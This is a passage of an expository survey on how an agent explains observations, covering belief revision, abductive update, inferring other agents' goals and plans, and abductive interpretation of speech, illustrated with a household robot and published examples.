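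A more serious limit is that abductive expansion cannot handle observations that contradict the agent's beliefs. Eliano (2026), in *AGM-like Paraconsistent Partial Meet Abductive Expansion Operation*, calls a surprising observation an anomaly if the agent's beliefs entail its negation, and a novelty if they entail neither it nor its negation. Abductive expansion works only for novelties. If K entails that the lawn is wet, any E that entailed a dry lawn would contradict K, so Pagnucco's agent would ignore the dry lawn. Pagnucco therefore also defined abductive revision, in which the agent first gives up the belief that contradicts the observation and then looks for an explanation. Eliano calls this operation quite limited.

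### When the sensor is wrong

AGM's success postulate requires the agent to accept every sentence it uses to revise its beliefs. Whether this is reasonable depends on what the sentences are about. Friedman and Halpern (2001) argue in *Belief Revision* that anyone who studies belief change must first be explicit about the situation they have in mind.

Boutilier, Friedman and Halpern, in *Belief Revision with Unreliable Observations*, compare two ways to describe what a robot observes when it checks a lawn with a noisy sensor. The observation can be a sentence about the sensor, such as "the sensor reads wet". The robot can safely accept this, but it then needs further beliefs that connect readings with the lawn. The observation can also be a sentence about the lawn, such as "the lawn is wet", which may be false. In this second case the success postulate makes no sense, because a robot that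 obeyed it would always believe the latest reading, even after a hundred readings to the contrary.

Their solution is to separate observing that the lawn is wet from the lawn's being wet. They rank whole histories, including what the agent observes, and add ranks where probability theory would multiply probabilities. Suppose the robot is confident that the lawn is dry, so that "dry" has rank 0 and "wet" has rank 3. A false reading of "wet" on a dry lawn has rank 1, and a correct one on a wet lawn has rank 0. Errors are independent of one another. After each reading, the robot adds the ranks and subtracts the smaller total from both:

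| "Wet" readings so far | Rank of dry | Rank of wet | What the robot believes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3 | Dry |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | Dry |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | Dry |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | Undecided |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | Wet |

The robot rejects the first two readings, but they make it more likely to accept later ones. This result depends on the assumption that errors are independent. If the sensor is stuck, a second false reading is expected after the first, so repeated readings add no evidence. An agent may never have good reason to believe some observations. Boutilier and colleagues imagine a market survey in which people exaggerate their salaries, so the agent may receive several figures and believe none of them.

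This approach fits Hobbs's account better than it may seem to. The robot can reject a reading of "wet" as information about the lawn and still meet the demand to explain its input, by concluding that the sensor made a mistake.

### Bayesian and Jeffrey updating

Bayesian updating raises the same issue. If the robot conditions on "the lawn is wet", the probability of a wet lawn becomes 1, which is the counterpart of the success postulate. If it conditions on "the sensor reads wet", the probability of a wet lawn depends on the sensor's reliability and the robot's prior beliefs.

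The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for evidence that leaves the agent uncertain. If the evidence changes the probability of B to q, the new probability of A is

P′(A) = q × P(A | B) + (1 − q) × P(A | not B).

In the earlier numerical example, the probability of rain was about 0.70 if the grass was wet and 0.02 if it was dry. If a glance through a dirty window makes the robot 80 percent sure that the grass is wet, the probability of rain becomes 0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.02, or about 0.56.

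Jeffrey's rule doesn't specify where the 80 percent comes from. According to Boutilier and colleagues, Moisés Goldszmidt and Judea Pearl objected that the rule takes the agent's final degree of belief in B as an input, and proposed using the strength of the evidence instead. In that example, the prior probability that the grass was wet was 0.26. Suppose the robot's observation through the window is four times as probable if the grass is wet as if it is dry. One look raises the probability of wet grass to 0.59, and a second, independent look raises it to 0.85. Under Jeffrey's rule, a second look that again gave 80 percent would change nothing.

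Probabilities allow finer distinctions than ranks, which correspond roughly to orders of magnitude. But ranks can help when an agent was certain and turns out to be wrong. If the robot gives a dry lawn a probability of 0, it can't condition on the lawn being dry, because that would mean dividing by zero. A plausibility ordering still ranks the worlds in which the lawn is dry, so the robot can use it to work out what to believe next.

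### When the world has changed

AGM assumes that the world stays the same while the agent learns about it. Hirofumi Katsuno and Alberto Mendelzon argued in 1991 that an agent needs a different operation, called update, when the world has changed. Suppose the robot knows that exactly one of two watering cans is full, but not which one. If it looks into the left can and finds it empty, it should revise its beliefs and conclude that the right can is full. If it learns instead that the neighbour has just made sure the left can is empty, it should update its beliefs without concluding that the right can is full, because the left can may have been the full one.

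In Katsuno and Mendelzon's theory, the agent takes each world it considers possible and asks how that world would most plausibly have changed to make the observation true. It then believes whatever is true in all the resulting worlds. Boutilier (1994), in *An Event-Based Abductive Model of Update*, points out that this doesn't explain why one change should be more plausible than another. He attributes the difference to the events that cause the changes, some of which are more plausible than others. To update, the agent finds an event that explains the observation and then predicts what else that event would have caused.

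In one of his examples, a database records that an employee, Fred, earns $40,000 and works in either Purchasing or Finance. It then receives the information that he earns $50,000. In Purchasing, the most plausible cause of such an increase is a raise without promotion, while in Finance it is a promotion. The database should therefore imply that Fred has been promoted if he is in Finance and hasn't if he is in Purchasing, which explains the observation without settling which explanation is true.

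Update on its own has a serious defect, because the agent can't use an observation to learn what the world was like before. In an example that *Generalized Update* takes from the computer scientist Robert Moore, someone dips litmus paper into a beaker that may contain an acid or a base. The paper turns blue, which should rule out the acid. But update requires the agent to explain how each possible world could have led to the blue paper, so it must still allow that the beaker held acid and that something extraordinary happened, such as someone switching the contents.

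Boutilier's generalized update combines the two operations. An explanation now has three parts, each with a rank:

rank of explanation = rank of the starting situation + rank of the event + rank of its outcome.

A warehouse agent believes that it is snowing on Route 1 and expects the trucks to be late, but one arrives on time. Suppose that snow has rank 0 and clear weather has rank 1. A fast journey has rank 2 in snow and rank 0 in clear weather, and always gets the truck in on time. The explanation with snow then has a total rank of 2, and the one with clear weather has a total of 1. The agent prefers the lower total, so it concludes that it wasn't snowing and expects the other trucks to be on time too. If fast journeys in snow had rank 0, the agent would keep believing that it was snowing.

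Plain revision and plain update are both special cases of this method. In the dry lawn example at the start of this section, the robot can likewise compare the hypothesis that the sprinkler never ran with the hypothesis that it ran and the sun has since dried the grass. In *Belief Change in the Context of Fallible Actions and Observations*, Hunter and Delgrande (2006) rank both actions and states at each moment, so their agent can also consider whether its senses were mistaken, its own action failed or something else intervened.

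### When nothing explains the observation

The theories differ most over an observation that the agent can't explain.

| Account | What happens to the agent's beliefs |
|---|---|
| AGM revision | The agent accepts the observation anyway |
| Boutilier and Becher's definition | The observation counts as its own explanation |
| Pagnucco's abductive expansion | Nothing changes |
| Boutilier's event-based update | The agent ends up believing every sentence |
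| Abductive revision in Bayerkuhnlein and colleagues | The agent suspends the beliefs that block an explanation and tries again |

The result is least acceptable for event-based update, where it occurs even if only one of the worlds the agent considers possible could not have produced the observation. Boutilier adopted this rule to stay close to Katsuno and Mendelzon's theory, but planned to relax it.

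Bayerkuhnlein and colleagues separate an agent's firm beliefs from its tentative hypotheses. Suppose a robot firmly believes that last night was clear and that it never rains on a clear night. It finds the street wet, and the only explanation among its hypotheses is that it rained and that rain wets the street. Its two firm beliefs together rule out rain, so the robot suspends one or both of them and can then adopt the explanation. A suspended belief becomes a tentative hypothesis, which the robot can reconsider later.

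Their method also lets the agent be cautious when it has several explanations. Suppose the robot firmly believes that rain wets the lawn and that it never rains on a clear night. It finds the lawn wet and keeps two explanations in play:

- It rained, and clear nights also wet the lawn, through dew.
- The night was clear, and clear nights wet the lawn.

The robot adds only what the two have in common, the rule about clear nights. This rule alone doesn't entail that the lawn is wet, so the robot doesn't yet firmly believe what it has observed. If the robot later learns that it rained, it adds this to its firm beliefs, which then entail that the lawn is wet. This is a precise version of Boutilier and Becher's suggestion that an agent has to explain an observation before accepting it. The drawback is that a cautious robot may go for some time without firmly believing that the lawn is wet.

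In Eliano's approach, a surprising fact must always lead the agent to add hypotheses, even contradictory ones, rather than leave its beliefs unchanged. To allow this, Eliano uses a paraconsistent logic, in which an agent can believe a sentence and its negation without having to believe every other sentence. A robot could then hold both "it rained" and "it didn't rain" as parts of rival explanations while it looked for more evidence. It would still need some way to choose between them when deciding whether to water the garden.

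Suspending beliefs helps only if the available hypotheses include an explanation. Bayerkuhnlein and colleagues assume that one exists, so an observation can be inexplicable only because the agent's firm beliefs rule out every explanation.

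## Explaining other agents' actions by their goals and plans

The robot can explain the water on the lawn by supposing that a neighbour watered it, but this does not explain why the neighbour did so. According to Hobbs's third claim, the best explanation of another agent's action is usually that it is a step in a plan. To apply this, the robot has to work out which of the things moving around it have plans and what those plans are.

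### When a goal explains more than a mechanism

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguishes several strategies for predicting behaviour. An observer taking the physical stance predicts what a thing will do from the laws of physics and what the thing is made of. An observer taking the intentional stance treats the thing as having beliefs and goals, and predicts that it will act sensibly on them. Because the intentional stance is only a way of predicting, an observer can take it towards anything, including things without minds.

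*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) uses three of Dennett's examples to show when it is better to explain a system by its goals and when by its mechanism. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why its path is a parabola, so physics does better. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat the room if it is too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, contains a network that can choose strong moves without searching ahead. A mechanical description of this network would be an enormous list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is very short.

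The paper turns this comparison into a calculation. A "device" hypothesis describes a system by a rule that leads from inputs to outputs. An "agent" hypothesis describes it by a goal that its outputs serve. Let M<sub>d</sub> be the probability that all the device hypotheses together, weighted by their priors, give to the observed behaviour, and let M<sub>g</sub> be the same for the agent hypotheses. If the observer starts with no preference between the two kinds, Bayes's rule gives

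P(agent | behaviour) = M<sub>g</sub> / (M<sub>d</sub> + M<sub>g</sub>).

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle that moves around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device responds only to its last move and to what is in the cell in front of it. There are 24 such situations with four possible moves in each, so there are about 280 trillion different devices. An agent wants to reach one of the balloons and usually makes a best move towards it.

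| What the triangle does | Better hypothesis | Odds in its favour |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 200 million to 1 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | Device | Over 10 million to 1 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | Agent | About 940 to 1 |
| Takes 66 steps to a balloon that is 36 steps away | Agent | About 98,000 to 1 |
| Heads for one balloon, then goes to another | Agent | Over 100 trillion to 1 |
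| Moves at random for 100 steps | Device | About 12 to 1 |

The path of the triangle that changes direction favours an agent over a device only if the observer considers agents that can switch goals along the way. If the observer assumes that each agent keeps one goal throughout, the same path favours a device by about a trillion to one.

The result also depends on what counts as a device. Suppose the observer counts every possible computer program as a device and gives shorter programs more weight, as in Solomonoff induction, an uncomputable ideal method of prediction. Some of these programs contain a planner and a goal, so they behave exactly like agents. Describing an agent as a device then adds at most the length of the planner to the description, however long the record of behaviour is. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising devices for their computing time. But agents' planning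 time isn't penalised, so nearly everything might then look like an agent, and they propose a heavier penalty on complicated goals to compensate. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) points out that the method was tested only in small gridworlds.

### Every system has some goal

In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) ask which systems an observer can consistently treat as pursuing a goal. Their observer knows how a system would respond to any sequence of inputs, and attributes to the system an imaginary environment in which "success" may occur at any step. This environment represents both what the system believes about its surroundings and what it wants, and need not resemble the real one. The observer may make this attribution if the system's behaviour maximises its chance of succeeding at least once in the imaginary environment.

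Every system has at least one permissible attribution. For example, if success is impossible whatever the system does, all behaviours are equally good. A stricter test would require the system's actual behaviour to be the only optimal one, but this excludes only systems that behave randomly. For any deterministic system, the observer can imagine an environment in which any departure from its actual behaviour makes success impossible. A falling stone, for example, passes the test as an agent that believes it must follow exactly this parabola. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), a companion paper, gives the proofs.

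McGregor and colleagues see this result as a challenge to detecting agents by their behaviour, as Orseau and colleagues do. The challenge is weaker if the observer penalises complicated goals. A goal that spells out every movement is about as long as a list of the movements, so it has no advantage over a mechanical description. The grid experiment avoided the problem by allowing only four goals. McGregor and colleagues accept that their framework can't show which attributions are natural or useful, and suspect that the answer involves limits on a system's memory and computing power.

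Their framework also shows that beliefs inferred from behaviour can be misleading. Suppose an agent's first step has a 0.9 probability of succeeding and leading to room X. Otherwise, it fails and leads to room Y. The agent can't tell the rooms apart. Action A would bring a second success in X, and action B would bring a first success in Y. Since the agent needs only one success, it should choose B. An observer who didn't know that one success was enough might conclude that the agent believes it is in Y, although the probability of being there is only 0.1.

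*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) gives a method for checking whether a system's internal states could represent beliefs about a partly hidden world, and whether the system acts optimally on those beliefs. The method examines these internal states rather than comparing how well different stances predict the system. A household robot can rarely inspect the agents around it in this way, so it has to rely on what they do.

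### From actions back to plans

Inferring an agent's plan from its actions is called plan recognition. Charniak and Goldman (1991), in *A Probabilistic Model of Plan Recognition*, describe it as constructing plans that could explain the actions and then selecting the best, which makes it a form of abduction. To select the best plan, their program uses general facts and rules to build a Bayesian network that links possible plans to the observed actions, and then finds the plans with the highest probability. Appelt and Pollack (1992) used weighted abduction for a similar purpose, looking for the lowest-weighted set of beliefs and intentions that would explain what an agent did.

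A program like Charniak and Goldman's must know in advance how probable each action is under each plan. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, avoid this by assuming that agents plan fairly well. Given a goal and a map, a planning program can work out which actions are efficient and so how likely the agent is to take them. Bayes's rule then reverses the calculation:

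P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment).

The probability that an agent chooses an action is proportional to exp(−β × effort), where effort is the expected effort of reaching the goal after choosing that action. The larger β is, the more consistently the agent chooses the best action. If β is 0, the agent acts at random.

Suppose the neighbour enters the garden and is equally likely to want the tap or the compost heap. The tap is four steps away if he goes left around the pond and six if he goes right. The heap is five steps away whichever way he goes. With β = 1, he goes left 88 percent of the time if he wants the tap, and 50 percent of the time if he wants the heap. If the robot sees him go left, the probability that he wants the tap rises to 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.50), or about 64 percent. If he goes right, it drops to about 19 percent. If the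 neighbour is more erratic, with β = 0.5, going left raises the probability only to about 59 percent.

### What people infer from a path through a maze

Baker and colleagues compared this method with human judgements in three experiments, using animations of "aliens" moving through a simple maze. In the first, 16 people watched part of a path and rated how likely the alien was to be heading for each of three marked places. In the second, another 16 saw a longer path and judged where the alien had been heading earlier. In the third, 23 people saw up to four complete paths by the same alien and predicted its route from a new starting point.

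The table shows how closely four models matched the average human ratings. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match.

| What the model assumes | Current goal | Earlier goal | Future route |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| A goal that can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| A fixed goal, possibly with a stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| The alien wants whatever it last moved towards | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

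The model in the last row does no real planning, yet it performs almost as well as the best model in the first two experiments. Most of the difference comes from a few cases. In some mazes, a gap in a wall offers a shortcut to place B. If the alien goes around the wall anyway, and its latest moves fit places A and B equally well, people rate A as nearly twice as likely as B. They seem to reason that an alien heading for B would have used the gap. The simple model ignores the earlier part of the path, so it rates A and B about equally.

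The third experiment shows why an observer sometimes needs to infer stops along the way as well as a final goal. Adding enough stops can explain any winding path, so the model gives complicated goals a lower prior. A single small detour could be a mistake. But if the alien makes a large detour through the same spot from several starting points, chance is a poor explanation, and both the people and the model expect it to go there again.

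These results support the idea that people explain movements by looking for an efficient plan, but no single model did best in all three experiments. The researchers told participants that the aliens were intelligent and, in the first two experiments, that they moved towards goals. The experiments therefore test how people decide which goal an agent has, rather than whether it has one.

Later work applies inverse planning to other mental states. *Help or Hinder* (Ullman, Baker and colleagues, 2009) uses it to infer whether one agent is trying to help or obstruct another, which requires a model of both agents' plans. *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind* (2023) extends the approach to social emotions, and explaining these requires a richer account of what people value.

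Bridewell and Langley (2011) argue in *A Computational Account of Everyday Abductive Inference* that people usually build a single explanation and extend it as new facts arrive, so a person watching a neighbour may not compare all the neighbour's possible goals. Their program repeatedly picks one belief, finds rules that connect it with others, and adds the connection that best fits its existing beliefs. It can assume that another agent has particular beliefs and goals in the same way. Building one explanation is faster than calculating a probability for every goal, but an early mistake can affect every later addition to the explanation.

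### A hundred questions about moving shapes

In 1944, the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a short film of two triangles and a circle moving in and around a box with a door. Viewers described the shapes as characters with goals, emotions and relationships. Triangle-COPA is a set of 100 two-choice questions about similar scenes. It includes only questions for which several people all agreed on the right answer.

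Gordon used the set to test Etcetera Abduction, which ranks explanations by the product of their assumptions' probabilities. The program received each scene as a list of actions in formal logic, so it didn't have to recognise them from the animation. It listed the most probable explanations, usually the top ten, and chose the answer that appeared in the more probable explanation.

In question 83, the circle runs up to the little triangle and pushes it, and the big triangle then chases the circle. The question is why. One answer is that the big triangle is angry about the push, and the other is that it is the circle's friend and wants to say hello. The program's best explanation combines eight numbers:

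| Step in the explanation | Probability |
|---|---|
| Someone who wants to attack another approaches them | 0.3 |
| Someone who wants to attack another pushes them | 0.1 |
| Someone who is angry at another chases them | 0.2 |
| Someone who likes the victim of an attack is angry at the attacker | 0.9 |
| The circle has a goal | 0.5 |
| That goal is to attack the little triangle | 0.1 |
| The big triangle likes the little triangle | 0.2 |
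| The events happen in this order | 1.0 |

The product is 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 1.0 = 0.000054. This is the program's estimate for the whole combination of assumptions, so it is tiny even though the answer is right. The estimate matters only for ranking this combination against others.

The program assumes anger because it has already assumed an attack to explain the approach and the push. Explaining the chase by anger then multiplies the total by 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.036, which is higher than the 0.01 for leaving the chase unexplained. Without the push, the program would have to assume the attack just to explain the anger. This would lower the figure to 0.0036, so the program would leave the chase unexplained.

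The example only partly fits Hobbs's third claim. The circle approaches and pushes because it has a goal, but the big triangle chases because of an emotion. Gordon's rule links anger directly to chasing without specifying what the big triangle hopes to achieve. An observer who looked only for plans would have to add a goal, such as revenge, that nothing in the scene requires.

The program answered 91 of the 100 questions correctly. For 56 of them, the answer followed from its top explanation. For the other 35, the answer followed only from a lower-ranked explanation, so a program that kept just its top explanation would have missed them. Gordon wrote the program's 136 rules about behaviour for these questions, so the score doesn't show how well it would handle new scenes.

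Three kinds of problem account for the nine failures:

- Seven questions ask how characters feel as a result of what happened. In one, the big triangle pulls the little triangle away from the circle while the two are hugging, and the right answer is that they are unhappy. Unhappiness is an effect here, so it explains nothing that the program has observed.
- Two questions, one of which also belongs to the first group, are about something a character doesn't do. A triangle goes to the door after a knock but hesitates to open it. The formal description ends when the triangle reaches the door, so the program has no hesitation to explain.
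- One question was too large. The big triangle and the circle each kiss the little triangle, wave and leave, which suggests that they are its parents. The description has 11 parts, many of them similar, and the program could not search all the ways of combining them within hours.

Gordon suggests solving the first problem by adding the question to the observations. If the program had to explain why the two shapes feel something, it could use a rule about separated friends. The failures on feelings suggest that understanding a situation also includes working out its consequences, which a search for causes alone won't find.

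### From written descriptions to moving images

Chemburkar, Feng and Gordon (2024), in *Evaluating Vision-Language Models on the TriangleCOPA Benchmark*, gave the same questions to models trained on text and images. OpenAI's GPT-4V answered all 100 correctly when it received a written description and instructions to treat the shapes as people, and 64 when it received frames from the video instead of the description. LLaVA-1.5, an openly available model, answered 87 and 53 correctly, respectively. Guessing would give about 50 correct answers.

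GPT-4V did with text, and without hand-written rules, what Gordon's program could do only with special preparation. However, the questions had been public for years and may have been in its training data. The models also struggled with basic questions about where the shapes were in the videos. They may have failed to see the actions they had to explain, so their low scores don't necessarily show that they were poor at inferring goals.

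*Evaluating point-light biological motion in multimodal large language models* (2025) found a similar weakness using dots that mark the joints of a moving body. People readily recognise actions and even intentions from the dots, but the models often failed to. Newer models have replaced those tested in both studies, so these scores are weak evidence of what the best models can do at the end of 2026.

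People's judgements of animated shapes seem to depend heavily on what the shapes are doing to each other. *Human Semantic Representations of Social Interactions from Moving Shapes* (2025) tested how well different measures predict which animations people consider similar. Of the language-based measures, the one based on the verbs in people's descriptions did best, and it added information that visual features alone did not provide.

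### Seeing goals that are not there

The shapes in these films have no goals. The correct answer to a Triangle-COPA question is the one human raters agreed on, so a high score shows that a program attributes goals as people do, not that the attributions are true. Baker and colleagues cite evidence that adults see minds in moving shapes even when an experimenter tells them not to.

Programs can also over-attribute goals and emotions. If a program's rules explain actions only by goals and emotions, it will find goals or emotions in every action it can explain. The device hypotheses of Orseau and colleagues offer some protection because they provide a mechanical alternative to each explanation by a goal. For the triangle that turns at walls, the rule "turn when there is a wall in front" explains its path better than a desire to avoid walls.

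Context can make the error more likely. In *Plan Recognition in Stories and in Life* (1989), Charniak and Goldman examine why readers of a story infer plans more readily than observers of ordinary life do. If a story mentions an object, the author probably had a reason to include it. A rope in the first paragraph of a crime story is therefore much stronger evidence of a plan than a rope in a neighbour's garage. Their model represents this difference with a single parameter in the network.

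Gordon makes a similar point about the six-word story "For sale: baby shoes, never worn." Readers who know it is a story infer that a child has died. In a newspaper advertisement, the same words more probably mean that the baby outgrew the shoes or that the parents preferred another pair. A robot that has learned about people mainly from stories might therefore overestimate the likelihood of dramatic explanations for what a neighbour does in the garden.

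### Why behaviour does not determine goals

Even if the robot is right to treat its neighbour as an agent, it may be unable to tell what he wants. Inverse planning works because it assumes that people pursue their goals fairly efficiently. But people make systematic mistakes, so an observer has to infer both what they want and how well they pursue it. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that behaviour alone can't separate the two.

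One way to model a person is with a reward function R, which measures how much the person values each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns those values into behaviour. The planner accounts for any mistakes the person makes. The observer knows the person's complete policy π, which is what they would do in every situation, and looks for pairs (p, R) that satisfy p(R) = π.

Suppose that the neighbour waters the lawn every evening. At least four pairs fit:

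| What he wants | How he acts |
|---|---|
| A healthy lawn | He does what helps |
| A dead lawn | He always does the opposite of what would help |
| Nothing | He waters the lawn whatever he wants |
| To make exactly these movements | He does whatever he values most at that moment |

The same construction works for any reward function, because one can always invent a planner that produces the observed behaviour from it. Watching the neighbour for longer can't show which description is right, since the observer already knows everything he would do. The choice matters for a robot that is trying to help him, because it will bring weedkiller if it believes the second description.

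Scientists often choose between hypotheses that fit equally well by preferring the simplest, a principle called Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair. Their argument against relying on it has three steps:

1. Running the planner on the reward function produces the policy. A program for any pair that fits is therefore, with a few extra lines, also a program for the policy.
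2. A program for the policy becomes a program for the third or fourth description above with a few more lines.
3. So no pair that fits can be much simpler than these empty descriptions.

The second description reverses both the values and the planner, which also takes only a few lines. We therefore can't use simplicity to tell what a person wants from its exact opposite.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the true description is considerably more complex than the empty ones, so a preference for simplicity would favour the wrong answer. A realistic planner must specify the size of every human bias. In one experiment, for example, thinking about the last digits of their social security number changed what people would pay for goods, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are rational, and sometimes change their minds when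 someone presents the question differently. The result about opposites doesn't depend on this conjecture. Both results assume a reasonable programming language, since one could design a language in which the true description is the shortest.

### How an observer might still find the goal

Measuring simplicity differently doesn't solve the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann show that at least one of the empty descriptions remains simple even if the measure also penalizes slow programs. Another proposal is that the planner and the reward function should be about equally complex. This rules out the third and fourth descriptions, but an observer could combine them, using one in some situations and the other in the rest.

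A more promising reply is that the observer can make assumptions about people. Baker and colleagues, for example, assume that their aliens prefer short routes and choose them with only random errors. That assumption can fail when errors are systematic. If the neighbour often forgets that he has already watered the lawn, an observer who expects only random errors may conclude that he wants the lawn waterlogged. Other researchers have therefore modelled particular weaknesses, such as overvaluing immediate rewards, and inferred these together with people's preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that some such assumptions could be enough. They point out that people often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational, so people must already share assumptions beyond a preference for simple explanations.

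The observer might also look inside the agent. In another of their examples, Alice has a strong hand at poker and decides to stay in against Bob. She may want his money and think, from the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and think, from his confident manner, that he has the better hand. She stays in either way, but a program for the first Alice would calculate odds from the cards, while a program for the second would study Bob's behaviour. The observer can use this difference only if they know what the parts of the program represent, which is much harder to establish for a brain than for code with helpful labels.

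For some purposes, the robot doesn't need to choose between the four descriptions of the neighbour. They all predict that he will water the lawn tonight, so they are equally good for deciding when to bring in the cushions. But they differ on what would help him and on what he would do if he became better at getting what he wants.

McGregor and colleagues consider it a strength of their approach that it permits many attributions, because they treat the intentional stance as the observer's choice. Hobbs can't accept this so easily, because he holds that an agent's plan causes its action, which implies that some attributions are true and others false, even if they predict the same behaviour. People can use their shared assumptions to pick out the true one, but a household robot doesn't automatically share them, so its designers have to build them in or find a way for it to learn them.

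## Explaining what other agents say and why they say it

Speech is a kind of action, so an agent that hears someone speak has two things to explain. Suppose the neighbour tells the household robot, "It rained last night." The robot can look for a reason why this would be true, which could be that a storm passed over the town, and a reason why the neighbour said it, perhaps to save the robot from watering the lawn. Hobbs calls the first kind of explanation the informational account of an utterance and the second the intentional account. He proposed his view of embedded agents while working out how the two fit together.

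### A model without a speaker

Hobbs's early programs looked only for informational accounts. In 1990 the computer scientists Norvig and Wilensky, in *A Critical Evaluation of Commensurable Abduction Models for Semantic Interpretation*, objected that this approach assumes a text is true and leaves out the speaker. One of their examples is the sentence "Mary said she had killed herself." If each part costs 3 to assume, the program can assume for a total of 6 that Mary said it and that she did it, without detecting the contradiction. Extra rules could allow for the possibility that Mary was lying, but not that the person reporting her words was, because the program's task is to explain why the sentence would be true.

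Hobbs puts their objection more strongly, saying that the hearer's real task is to explain what the speaker was trying to accomplish. Most researchers in language processing had held this view since the mid-1970s, treating an utterance as a step in the speaker's plan, which the hearer had to discover.

Hobbs accepts that a hearer needs the intentional account, but replies that it contains the informational one. His handbook chapter expresses this as a formula:

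intentional account = goal(A, cognize(B, informational account))

A is the speaker and B is the hearer. "Cognize" covers believing, considering or taking any other mental attitude towards something. A wants B to take some such attitude towards a particular content, so B has to work out both what that content is and why A wanted to convey it.

### "The Boston office called"

Even a short sentence leaves much of its content unstated. "The Boston office called" doesn't specify which office the speaker means or how it is related to Boston. The hearer also has to infer that a person called, because an office can't. Using the name of one thing for something related to it, as the speaker does here, is called metonymy.

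Hobbs handles all these problems with weighted abduction. The program translates the sentence into a list of statements, then proves or assumes each one using knowledge that the speaker and hearer share. The penalties below follow *Interpretation As Abduction*, which sets a high penalty for assuming things that a hearer should already be able to identify. The name "Boston" gets a high penalty, like a phrase beginning with "the".

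| What the program must establish | How it does so | Price of assuming it instead |
|---|---|---|
| There is a Boston | It knows the city | 10 |
| There is an office | It knows of one | 10 |
| The office is related to Boston | It knows the office is in Boston | 20 |
| The caller is a person | It knows that John is a person | 10 |
| The caller is the office or is related to it | It knows that John works there | 20 |
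| The caller called | It assumes this | 3 |

This proof has an assumption cost of 3, compared with 73 for assuming everything. As by-products of the proof, the program has identified the office, worked out that "Boston office" means an office in Boston, and found a person who could have called. It had to assume only the call, which Hobbs takes to be the new information the speaker wanted to convey.

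The example works because the program's knowledge base includes only one employee. If it also included Jane, the program would find two equally good proofs, one in which John called and one in which Jane did. A person would conclude only that somebody at the office had called.

The same method can connect sentences. Hobbs adapts a well-known example by the computer scientist Terry Winograd: "The police prohibited the women from demonstrating. They feared violence." The program looks for a relation between the two sentences and finds that the fear could have caused the ban, because people don't want what they fear, demonstrations can cause violence, and those in authority prohibit what they don't want. This explanation works only if the police were afraid, so the program takes "they" to mean the police. If the text went on to say that they had never demonstrated before and didn't know that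 violence might result, "they" would have to mean the women.

### "What's a ratchet wrench?"

Hobbs takes his next example from dialogues that the computer scientist Barbara Grosz collected in the 1970s. An apprentice is repairing an air compressor while an expert in another room sends instructions by computer terminal. The expert tells her to tighten a bolt with a ratchet wrench, and she asks what a ratchet wrench is. The expert tells her that it is between the wheel puller and the box wrenches, instead of defining it.

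To explain the question, Hobbs treats it as a statement that the apprentice wants to know what the wrench is. The program can prove this from a goal it already knows about:

1. She wants to use the wrench.
2. To use it, she has to know where it is, so she wants to know that.
3. To know where it is, she has to know what it is, so she wants to know that too.

This is the informational account, although it already mentions goals, because the content of the question is itself a goal. The intentional account has to explain why she typed the question. She tells the expert what she wants to know so that he will know she wants it and give her the answer. The proof uses general rules, for example that people often do what they want to do and sometimes help others reach their goals. It needs seven et cetera conditions, because any of these rules can fail. The program then has to prove that the apprentice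 wants to know what the wrench is, which it has already done in the informational account. In this example, the intentional account therefore contains the informational one, as Hobbs claims.

The proof doesn't determine which of her goals the expert should serve. His answer met her second-to-last goal, while a definition would have met the last one. His answer also shows that the third step is too strict, because the apprentice can find an unfamiliar tool between two familiar ones and learn what it is by looking at it. Hobbs acknowledges sidestepping the question of what it means to know what something is.

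### "Boys will be boys"

In the compressor dialogue, the same reading of the words serves both accounts, but the accounts can also favour different readings. For example, two parents are talking in a playground, and one says that the other's son, Johnny, is acting up. The other replies, "Boys will be boys." Taken literally, this is a tautology, so the program can very easily explain why it is true. But nobody needs to be told that boys are boys, so this reading doesn't explain why the parent said it.

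Hobbs therefore starts from the parent's goal of avoiding blame for Johnny's behaviour. The parent would escape blame if Johnny couldn't help misbehaving. Since Johnny is a boy, it would be enough that boys in general misbehave. "Boys will be boys" can convey this if the second "boys" means how boys typically act.

Hobbs gives no costs for this example, but invented ones show how the choice works:

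| Reading | Cost of explaining the content | Cost of explaining why she said it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A particular boy is a boy | 1 | 20 (unexplained) | 21 |
| All boys are boys | 2 | 20 (unexplained) | 22 |
| Boys typically misbehave | 8 | 4 | 12 |

The program has to minimise the penalties for content and purpose together. If it first chose the content with the lowest penalty and only then looked for a purpose, it would settle on one of the literal readings. The result also depends on the penalty for leaving a remark unexplained. If that penalty were 5 instead of 20, the program would choose a literal reading.

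A hearer can also infer a missing fact by recognising a speaker's purpose. Hobbs planned to analyse an example by Johanna Moore and Martha Pollack in which someone says that George Bush supports big business and is sure to veto a certain bill. A hearer who knows nothing about the bill can recognise that the speaker is offering the first claim as evidence for the second, and infer that the bill would hurt big business.

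### Why the speaker's intention is not enough

Hobbs gives three reasons for keeping a separate account of what the words convey, even if the hearer also needs to find the speaker's purpose.

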